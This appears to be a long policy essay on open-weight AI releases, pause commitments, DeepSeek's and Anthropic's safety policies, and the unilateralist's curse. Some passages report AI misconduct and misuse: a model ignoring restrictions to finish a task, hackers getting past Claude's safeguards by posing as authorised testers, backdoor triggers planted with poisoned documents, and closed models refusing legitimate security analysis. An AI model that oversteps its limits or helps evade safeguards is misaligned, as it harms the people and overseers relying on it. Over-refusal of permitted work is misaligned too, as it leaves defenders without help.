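Outside testers can catch some of this. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and the results came out on 25 November. Fangcun AI independently assessed V4.1, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun found the model much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to the leading closed models in several areas, but it also found cases in which the model ignored restrictions to finish a task.

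Fangcun's chief executive notes that open weights make such assessments easier because researchers can examine the model directly. This helps people decide whether to use a model, and helps a developer make decisions about its next one. But a developer has to decide whether to publish a model before most outsiders can examine its weights, so independent tests can inform that decision only if the developer chooses to give testers early access. Nothing reported about DeepSeek's policy requires it to do so.

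### The lowest tier rises with every publication

Whether a model is in L1 depends almost entirely on what other developers have published. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and the frontier is at 70. An unpublished DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model moves to L1 and needs only the usual evaluation, although it is just as dangerous as before.

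A good argument for this rule is that a worse model adds little to what attackers can do if they can already download a better one. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible, and a developer that ignored it would hold back models for almost no benefit. Other companies apply the same reasoning to theft. A safety framework from August 2025, available from METR (2025), waives some of its rules for protecting unreleased weights if a better open-weight model is already on the market.

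The reasoning gets weaker when developers apply it repeatedly. Five releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, and no developer is accountable for the total. A worse model may also be much cheaper to run, so it can give a dangerous ability to people who could not afford the better one. If Moonshot's release in the example was a mistake, DeepSeek would still treat it as the baseline under its policy.

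DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. This shows that the company has noticed the problem, but the record does not limit how much cumulative risk its models add.

How fast the standard rises depends on the developers with the weakest rules. A model can raise the standard only by beating the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek's policy would put such a model in L2. If every open-weight developer followed that policy, each increase would have to pass a red-line analysis first. But as long as one capable developer has no such rule, its releases can raise the standard without that analysis, and the others may then publish models up to the new level with little scrutiny.

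The boundary of L3 also moves. Each new closed model raises the frontier, so a level of hacking ability that counts as L3 today may count as L2 in a few months. If all the closed developers paused, this would stop, and a model that caught up with theirs would be in L3 and stay there until somebody released a better one. A broad pause could therefore make DeepSeek's policy stricter than it is now, which the replaceability argument leaves out.

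### The Chinese government

A Chinese developer that wanted to publish might not be allowed to. Webster writes that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

Chinese officials have had good reasons to support open weights. A paper on the commerce ministry's website, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI普惠化平权化发展* (April 2025), recommended building on DeepSeek's success to spread AI through the economy. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (quoted in The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

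Webster thinks some people misread the speech as a promise that China would keep publishing whatever the risk. Xi offered four views on AI, and in the second he called for "security and controllability". He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness had also appeared in a 2017 government plan, before anyone was thinking about open-weight language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

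Because the government already watches closely what people say online, he thinks officials are unlikely to worry about dissidents using uncensored models, though many people expect them to. He considers it entirely possible that hacking aimed at Chinese interests would change officials' minds. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, made a similar forecast to Shen (2026), saying that China might decide, as the United States had, that models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially as open weights.

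In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed new export controls. According to Ding and Anderson, the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials judge "world-leading". The rules were still a proposal in mid-November, and no later report shows that the ministry has adopted them.

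If it does, a Chinese company that took the lead would have trouble publishing its model, which would be world-leading almost by definition. Publishing weights on an international website gives them to every country at once. The final rules might exempt open-weight models, or officials might not enforce them. But one analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its best models as strategic assets, and a government that sees them that way has an obvious reason not to give them to the American companies that have just lost the lead.

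In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. This seems the most reasonable reading, because publishing models that trail the frontier brings China influence and puts pressure on American companies' prices. Those benefits will probably keep the government supportive as long as Chinese models are behind.

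If a Chinese developer took the lead and kept its weights closed, the open-weight version of the argument would be weaker. Even if the model's owners were careless, the developer and the Chinese government could still switch it off. People in Washington may not trust either of them to do so, but the ordinary replaceability argument already covers that worry about who controls the model.

On this evidence, a Chinese developer would more likely than not keep its best model closed once it had a clear lead. The 50% chance used earlier to illustrate step 4 therefore looks somewhat high for a Chinese successor. It might be about right for a company such as Nvidia, which can profit from free models and whose government has no settled policy on them.

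### One publisher may be enough

The leader's incentives may matter less than they seem, because there will always be a developer in second place. If Moonshot took the lead and closed its models, DeepSeek or Z.ai would have the same reasons to publish that Moonshot has now. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight models. Even if all but one of them kept a dangerous model private, the remaining one could still make the same capabilities available to everyone.

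This is a serious objection to relying on any one company's policy, but it only partly defends step 4. Suppose the American companies pause at some level of capability because they consider the next level dangerous. Moonshot reaches that next level and keeps its model closed, and six months later Z.ai reaches it and publishes. Anyone can then download the kind of model the pause was meant to prevent. But by that time Moonshot has built a stronger model, the strongest in the world, and can still withdraw it. The result looks a lot like 2026, except that a different company is in the lead.

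#### The unilateralist's curse

The danger that one developer's mistake defeats everyone else's caution is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to guess whether it would do more good than harm. The person with the most optimistic guess is the most likely to act. If the action is harmful, the chance that somebody misjudges it badly enough to act grows with the number of people. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

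Suppose that five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that a given developer gets it right is 90%. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, which is about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

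If seven developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the model, the chance that it becomes public rises to 52%.

#### Where the decisions are not independent

The 41% figure holds only if each developer decides independently, but developers influence one another and rely on the same information. For instance, Chinese developers use some of the same experts. Concordia AI helped write both Z.ai's framework and the one from which DeepSeek took its red lines, and it also assessed a DeepSeek model. If its methods missed a danger, several companies could miss it too.

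Shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one developer errs. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance of publication would be 10%. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a shared mistake that leads all five to publish, and that each developer otherwise makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total chance of publishing to 10%. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 28%. A shared mistake makes five models public instead of one, but the first publication is enough to make the capability impossible to recall.

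Rivals' behavior can also make a developer more likely to publish. A developer that expects a rival to publish next month may see little harm in going first, which would push its own chance of publishing above 10%. It might also publish because its rivals have held back, since it would then have the market for open-weight models to itself. If the mistakes never coincided, the five 10% chances would add up to 50%.

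Governments can reduce the number of independent decisions. If Beijing had to approve every release, the seven Chinese developers would act more like a single decision-maker, at least for the most dangerous models. If three governments decided for all their developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a release, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 27%. China's draft export rules might do more to limit the curse than any company's policy, whatever the ministry's reasons for proposing them.

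Developers also make the decision more than once. If five developers each built four such models in a year, and each of the 20 decisions independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong publication would be 88%. That figure is surely too high, because a company that has decided not to publish one model will probably treat the next one similarly. Still, a low error rate for each decision may give little protection over several years.

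Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Such people might discuss the decision first, or take others' restraint as evidence that they are missing something. DeepSeek's top tier is a little like this, since the company needs extra proof before it publishes a capability that only closed developers have had until then. In its bottom tier, however, one rival's decision to publish counts as a reason for less scrutiny, even if every other developer held back.

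## What the lost ability to halt costs, and what open weights give in return

Step 5 of the replaceability argument is the claim that losing the ability to halt a model outweighs the benefits of open weights. That depends on how likely a model is to prove dangerous after release, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would have halted it if they could.

### Option value

Economists learned to put a price on irreversible choices by studying land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. An owner who waits a year can still build, but one who builds now cannot restore the wilderness if people turn out to value it.

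Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting can still be the right choice when building looks slightly better on average, because only an owner who waits can act on what she learns. This holds even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), finding that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

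Keeping a choice open is useful only to people who learn something in time and are willing to act on it. If a developer hosts a model for a year, learns nothing about its dangers and would never withdraw it anyway, it doesn't benefit from being able to withdraw it.

### A two-year example

A hypothetical developer has to decide how to release a new model that people will use for two years. The numbers in this example are invented, and their units could be billions of dollars or any other measure of benefit and harm to society.

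Publishing the weights brings benefits of 10 a year. Hosting the model brings 8, because a hosted model reaches fewer people and they can't adapt it as freely. There is a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous at the end of the first year. A dangerous model brings no benefit in the second year and causes 100 of harm if it is still in circulation.

| Choice | First year | Second year if safe (90%) | Second year if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
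|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −100 | 9 |
| Host, and withdraw if dangerous | 8 | 8 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Host for a year, then publish if safe | 8 | 10 | 0 | 17 |

The expected value of publishing now is

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 + 9 − 10 = 9,

and the expected value of hosting is

8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 + 7.2 = 15.2.

Nine times out of ten the model is safe, and publishing gives 20 over the two years while hosting gives 16. A developer that publishes will therefore usually look right afterwards, and people will be able to cite a long list of releases that did no great harm. That list is some evidence that the 10% is too high, but it is little evidence about the 100.

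The third row comes closest to what Arrow and Fisher had in mind. The developer hosts the model for a year and publishes its weights only if the model proves safe. It loses 2 in the first year and avoids the expected loss of 10 in the second. This is a good argument for releasing models in stages, as long as any danger appears within the first year.

The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. Publishing now is better than hosting with withdrawal if the chance of danger is below about 4%. At a 10% chance, it is better if the harm is less than 38.

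### A reluctant host and a rival that publishes

The example assumes that the host always withdraws a dangerous model, which is generous. If it does so with probability *q*, hosting is worth

8 + 7.2 − 10 × (1 − *q*) = 5.2 + 10*q*.

The value of hosting is more than 9 only if *q* is above 0.38. Someone who thinks a closed developer has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing a dangerous model would put hosting at 7.2 and, with these numbers, should prefer publishing. There is little evidence that closed developers would withdraw a profitable model, which is a real weakness in the case for hosting.

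However, the threshold falls as the possible harm rises. If the harm from the dangerous model would be 1,000 instead of 100, hosting is better as long as the chance of withdrawal is above 3.8%. An unreliable off switch is therefore a much better reason to give up the benefits of openness when the worst case is a catastrophe than when it is mild.

A rival can also spoil the host's option. Suppose that four months into the second year, another developer publishes an equally capable model with the same dangers. If the model is safe, people get four months of the hosted model and eight months of the published one, which is worth 2.7 + 6.7, or about 9.3. If it is dangerous, the host withdraws its own copy, but the rival's does eight months' worth of harm, about 66.7. With the rival's benefits and harms both included, hosting is worth

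8 + 0.9 × 9.3 − 0.1 × 66.7 ≈ 9.7.

Hosting's advantage over publishing has fallen from 6.2 to 0.7. If the rival publishes within about the first 15 months, publishing is the better choice.

This is a problem for people who want closed developers to keep the ability to halt, because open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by roughly four to nine months. At that lag, the rival's model would come out during the first year, before anyone had discovered the danger. If it came out after six months, hosting would be worth 8, slightly less than publishing. The ability to withdraw a model only helps if people find its faults before rivals publish a model that matches it.

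Finding the fault can also help by deterring the rival from publishing. The calculation assumed that the rival would publish a kind of model already known to be dangerous. If the discovery persuades it to hold back half the time, hosting is worth about 13.1 instead of 9.7. DeepSeek's policy, if it is in force, makes such restraint somewhat more likely, though a single developer without such a policy could still publish.

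### Counting only the added harm

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, somebody would have to measure the marginal risk of publishing a model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues explain how to do this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A researcher should name a specific threat, establish how bad it is without open-weight models and what already protects against it, and look for evidence of what risk the models add. They should also assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

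A test can show that an open-weight model writes convincing scam emails, but criminals could already write such emails themselves or ask a closed model. Banks and email filters also stop many scams, however well written they are. The marginal risk is the money that victims lose only because criminals had this model, which is much harder to measure than the quality of an email. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed had not compared the risk from open models with the risk that existed without them.

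The argument about pausing should compare publishing a model with hosting the same model. A hosted model can also help criminals, so publishing it adds only the harm that the host would have prevented.

Safeguards are one way a host can prevent harm, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test that suggests they matter. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave models offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Part of this difference comes from how the two companies trained their models, and would remain if both were hosted. Closed models are not reliably safe either. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

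The marginal risk of an open-weight model can also extend to other models. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because their hosts monitor them. Counting only the harm done with the published model would miss this risk.

### Misuse so far

The clearest case of harm added by open weights involves images of child sexual abuse. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, published by Far.ai, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images online. The charity reports that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody can moderate what they make. A host could refuse the requests and report the user, so publishing the weights does add to the harm. But these image generators are already public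 and small enough to run at home, so keeping the strongest new models closed would do little about them.

The evidence on hacking is more recent and harder to interpret. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the October 2026 attacks in 14 countries were a spying campaign that used DeepSeek and another commercial language model. The hackers used ARTEX, a security-testing program in which a person sets the goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

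The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that over 11 days, a group with links to China attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telephone companies. CrowdStrike judged that the group had got into about 140 of them, though it confirmed further activity inside only nine. The company saw more than 1,500 commands an hour with ARTEX, compared with perhaps 40 for a person typing them.

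An attack on that scale is serious, but it is weak evidence against open weights. The group had been spying on governments since 2021, so it did not need AI to begin. ARTEX can use any AI model, according to Microsoft, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). It is unclear whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or paid for a hosted DeepSeek service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have cut them off, and publishing the weights added nothing to the harm.

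CrowdStrike's other report that month mostly concerns closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, says that four groups attacked health care and government organisations between May and August, mostly using versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was an authorised security test.

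This suggests that a host's safeguards stop less misuse than the SaferAI test implies. Anthropic can at least close an account after linking it to an attack, but these campaigns went on for months. The researchers could study the four groups only because the groups had left their servers open to anyone. More careful criminals with a private copy of an open-weight model would be harder to catch, so hackers may rely on such models more than the known cases suggest.

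Open weights may help attackers most by lowering their costs. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the four groups used fairly simple software and still broke into many organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the number of tokens hackers can afford limits such campaigns more than their engineering skill does. In a single break-in during the spying campaign, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. The AISI tests found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what Claude did for a long simulated attack.

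ARTEX also illustrates the recall problem on a small scale. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that ARTEX's developer shut the project down after hackers adopted it, but thousands of archived copies and renamed versions remained online. ARTEX is ordinary software and spreads more easily than a frontier model's weights, which are much larger, but its developer still couldn't recall it by shutting the project down.

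The ability to halt is most valuable for preventing catastrophes, and none of these cases comes close to one. Outside abuse images, the harm that publishing weights demonstrably added looks limited for models up to late 2026. This suggests that the chance of catastrophe from those models was low, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a model with capabilities no earlier model had.

### Research, privacy and price

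Many AI safety researchers value open weights because they can look inside the model. A researcher with only a chat window can see the model's answers but not the internal processes behind them, and the host may change the model halfway through an experiment. With the weights, a university group can retrain the model, remove parts of it and let others repeat the work years later. Casper, who studies how to make safeguards harder to remove, says it is hard to overstate how much good this does and suggests that a good future with AI may depend on it.

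Releasing a model's weights helps people learn whether it is dangerous, but keeping it hosted preserves the option to halt it if it is. A developer could get some of both benefits by giving selected researchers full access before it publishes the weights. But the developer would choose those researchers, and it may leave out its harshest critics.

Open weights can help protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that a company with a closed model can only promise to keep data confidential, whereas an open-weight model lets users make sure of it themselves. He is right about this, although he isn't neutral, since he used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image generators.

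Open weights also let people adapt a model for uses that a large company would ignore. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Most of these probably have few users, but no single company would have made even a thousand of them.

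Published models are also cheap, because hosting companies compete to sell access to them. Customers responded quickly. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of the text handled by OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to many models, and its customers can easily switch to a cheaper one, so its figures probably overstate the shift in the wider market.

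Open weights let anyone inspect a model, but inspection may not find every flaw. According to the Manhattan Institute, CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Outsiders discovered this by testing the model, which is a point in favour of openness. But a developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, could hide instructions that take effect only in rare circumstances. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such a trigger. A search that finds no trigger does not prove that the model has none.

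Many of these benefits don't require publishing the best model. Last year's may be good enough for a hospital that needs help with patient notes or a student learning how models work. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American AI companies publish capable but older models on a regular schedule, after an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. If this worked, the public would get much of what openness offers while the strongest models stayed under someone's control. In the two-year example, hosting the frontier model would then cost less than 2 a year.

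### Concentrated power

Brooks would object that people who can only download older models still depend on a few companies for the best ones. He calls this dependence "digital feudalism". If AI does a growing share of the world's work, the owners of the best models could decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and their customers would have no alternative. A government could also use a few closed companies to control what its citizens may ask.

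The most important benefit of open weights may be that nobody can take a model away from its users, which directly conflicts with the ability to halt it. A company that can switch a model off for everyone to prevent a disaster can also cut off a customer it dislikes. People who trust neither companies nor governments with that power have a good reason to want open weights.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies to concentrated power. A company that controls the strongest models for ten years might gain so much money and political influence that nobody could later end its control. Keeping models closed could then be as irreversible as publishing them, so anyone who wants to keep choices open would have to weigh both dangers. Publication becomes irreversible within hours, while a monopoly takes years to build, so courts and voters have some chance to react. That favours hosting in the short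 run, but it does not settle whether a world of permanently closed models would be easier to correct.

Open weights spread power less evenly than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the owners of data centres can run far more copies of a model than anyone else. Most people who use open weights also depend on others to train new models. Brooks admits that only a few rich companies may be able to train frontier models, and that those willing to publish them may stop doing so.

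### Defence with an open-weight model

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with the leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because questions about how a break-in works look much like preparation for one. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers.

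This is a strong example because it reverses the usual roles. A closed developer's agents carried out the attack, and a published Chinese model with weak safeguards helped the victim. The model was useful because of the same lack of refusals that worried SaferAI.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. Delangue's company depends on people sharing models, and the one successful investigation he draws on doesn't show that defenders usually gain more than attackers.

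A closed developer could also have prevented the problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted version of its model. That would help large, well-known organisations most. A small clinic attacked on a Saturday night would have trouble proving that it deserved access, but it might also have trouble running GLM-5.2.

### Irreversible does not mean harmful

Brooks gives the best general case for publishing even frontier models. Like a published model, a scientific paper or a programming language can't be taken back, and nobody concludes that people should stop publishing papers or languages. An irreversible step is dangerous because of the harm it leads to, and Brooks wants evidence of serious harm before anyone restricts a general-purpose technology. He says people should treat AI as they treated fire, by sharing it and then building fire engines and writing fire codes.

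The analogy works because a model's weights are only one of the things needed to cause harm. A would-be poisoner also needs chemicals, and a fraudster needs a bank that will pay out. Brooks lists those who can step in at these later points, including banks, security companies and firms that make synthetic DNA. If they do their jobs well, a dangerous model in circulation may do much less harm than the 100 in the two-year example. If defences cut that harm below 38, publishing would be the better choice in the example, even if the host always withdrew dangerous models.

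Society also gets time to build such defences. Closed models usually reach a new level of ability several months before open-weight models do, so defenders can see which abilities are coming and use the stronger closed models to prepare. Bengio and colleagues describe AI that finds unknown flaws in software before attackers do. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit such a flaw. AI could also help convert old, insecure programs into safer code.

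Other defences work whatever model an attacker uses. An organisation that keeps backups offline can recover from a ransomware attack without paying. A DNA company that checks orders can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend that specialists in each field lead this work and exchange information with AI safety institutes. They believe openness won't survive without such defences, because one serious misuse could turn the public against open-weight models.

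Early signs suggest that defenders can keep up with some attacks. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers tools like ARTEX easier to detect than human hackers, because they send so much traffic and touch almost everything they find. A company that monitors its network should notice such an attack. The centre warned that this may change once somebody builds a quieter tool.

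Brooks went further in August 2025 and said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was reasonable then, at least for hacking, but it does not fit a campaign that made more than 1,500 moves an hour against foreign ministries a year later. His more general point, that restrictions should rest on evidence, is harder to dismiss, but when a decision is irreversible, waiting for firm evidence of harm means waiting until it is too late to change course.

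### When there is too little time to adapt

Defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital has to find the money, test new software on machines that patients depend on and train its staff. If that takes 12 months and open-weight models match a closed model's new ability after six, the hospital has six months without adequate protection. Closed models will also have gained further abilities by then, so the hospital has to start the work again.

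Publishing a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. It can even put them in more danger, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

Defences also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports were ready to operate again fairly soon, but flights were delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a bank with excellent security may have to close if an attack cuts off its electricity. The slowest essential service can determine how long a society needs to adapt, and a lag of a few months gives a power grid little time.

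Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most defences against AI misuse work, and judged that known spending on them was small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Governments could spend much more, so the low spending is partly due to a lack of will.

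Some harms leave little room for adaptation, however much anyone spends. If a model helped someone release a new contagious disease, doctors could develop a vaccine, but many people might die first. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Better defences next year would not help a child whose image has already been abused. Protection against harms like these is useful only if it works before the first serious misuse, as checks on DNA orders or a decision not to publish can.

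The adaptation argument also depends on open-weight models being behind closed ones. If an open-weight developer led instead, as in the replaceability argument's scenario, defenders would first see a new ability when that developer released it. A staged release would give them some notice, but only about twelve days in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

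## Whether this is a reason for a careful developer not to pause

The last step of the replaceability argument is that the danger of an open-weight successor gives a careful developer a further reason to keep going. In 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, partly because of what less careful rivals might do. Anthropic did not cite open weights as a reason, but its policy is an example of a developer acting on the more general argument.

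### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The rules required stricter safeguards whenever a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if they fell behind its models.

Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had reached a dangerous level. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It therefore had a weak case for asking others to act. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one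 company acting alone might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. The announcement cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the main argument against pausing alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

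Neither the policy nor the announcement mentions open-weight models. The least careful company Anthropic describes could just as well be a closed developer with poor safeguards, so it would be wrong to attribute the open-weight version of the argument to Anthropic.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The July policy keeps two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also count if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The commitments are:

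- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

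Neither commitment covers a careless competitor close behind, which is the case the replaceability argument is about. An open-weight competitor would probably count as careless, because Anthropic's standard for contained risk includes protecting the weights against well-resourced thieves, and a developer that had published its weights could hardly meet it. So if such a developer were about to reach the threshold, Anthropic would no longer be bound to delay. The policy doesn't define "soon" or a "significant" lead, so it is unclear whether a competitor six months behind would be close enough.

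Anthropic can still pause even when it has not committed to doing so. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, and the July policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. It must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

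These conditions became less hypothetical on 10 November, when, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned the other way. Anthropic was still working out what the finding implied. If a highly capable model is imminent, whether Anthropic must delay depends mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

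### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it more bluntly than the company does, while stressing that the views are his own. He thinks it was never a good idea to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't. He also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgement by putting enormous pressure on staff to find that a model wasn't dangerous, since declaring it dangerous would have forced a very costly pause.

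Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning. A company will probably stop being able to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous. He expects that if Anthropic paused in between, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He adds that a call for everyone to stop is more credible from a company that is winning.

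Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he doubts that anyone could describe them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. This is a good argument against promising to pause, but it leaves open whether Anthropic should pause when it faces the decision. He doesn't mention open weights either.

Many critics worry that a company that leaves itself free to decide later will decide in its own favour, and Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post, describes an exchange on the subject between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the new policy alongside other signs that Anthropic was racing, such as deals for $500 billion worth of computing and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list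 of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

The case against pausing assumes that a developer loses its influence when it loses the lead. Amodei (2026) concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can still raise standards across the industry when it isn't leading, though less powerfully. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* uses this concession and argues that Anthropic's race for the lead also encourages other companies to race.

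A paused developer would also keep some of its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. A company that stopped training could keep studying its existing models, at least while it could pay for the work. It would eventually miss problems that appear only in stronger models, but this would probably not become a serious loss for months or years.

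### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a modest version of what the company had stopped promising to do. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wants to use the time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment with human values, and that it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the strongest AI first, but he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

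OpenAI's response gives a little evidence about how rivals behave when one developer holds back. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours, for flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. OpenAI didn't seem eager to exploit the delay, but publishing a proposal is easy, and six weeks was too short to give the company much chance to do so.

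The delay may also be smaller than it sounds. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. The writer believes something was postponed, because an earlier version of the claim appeared in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But rivals can't verify the delay, so it gives them little reason to delay as well.

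### How long a lead lasts

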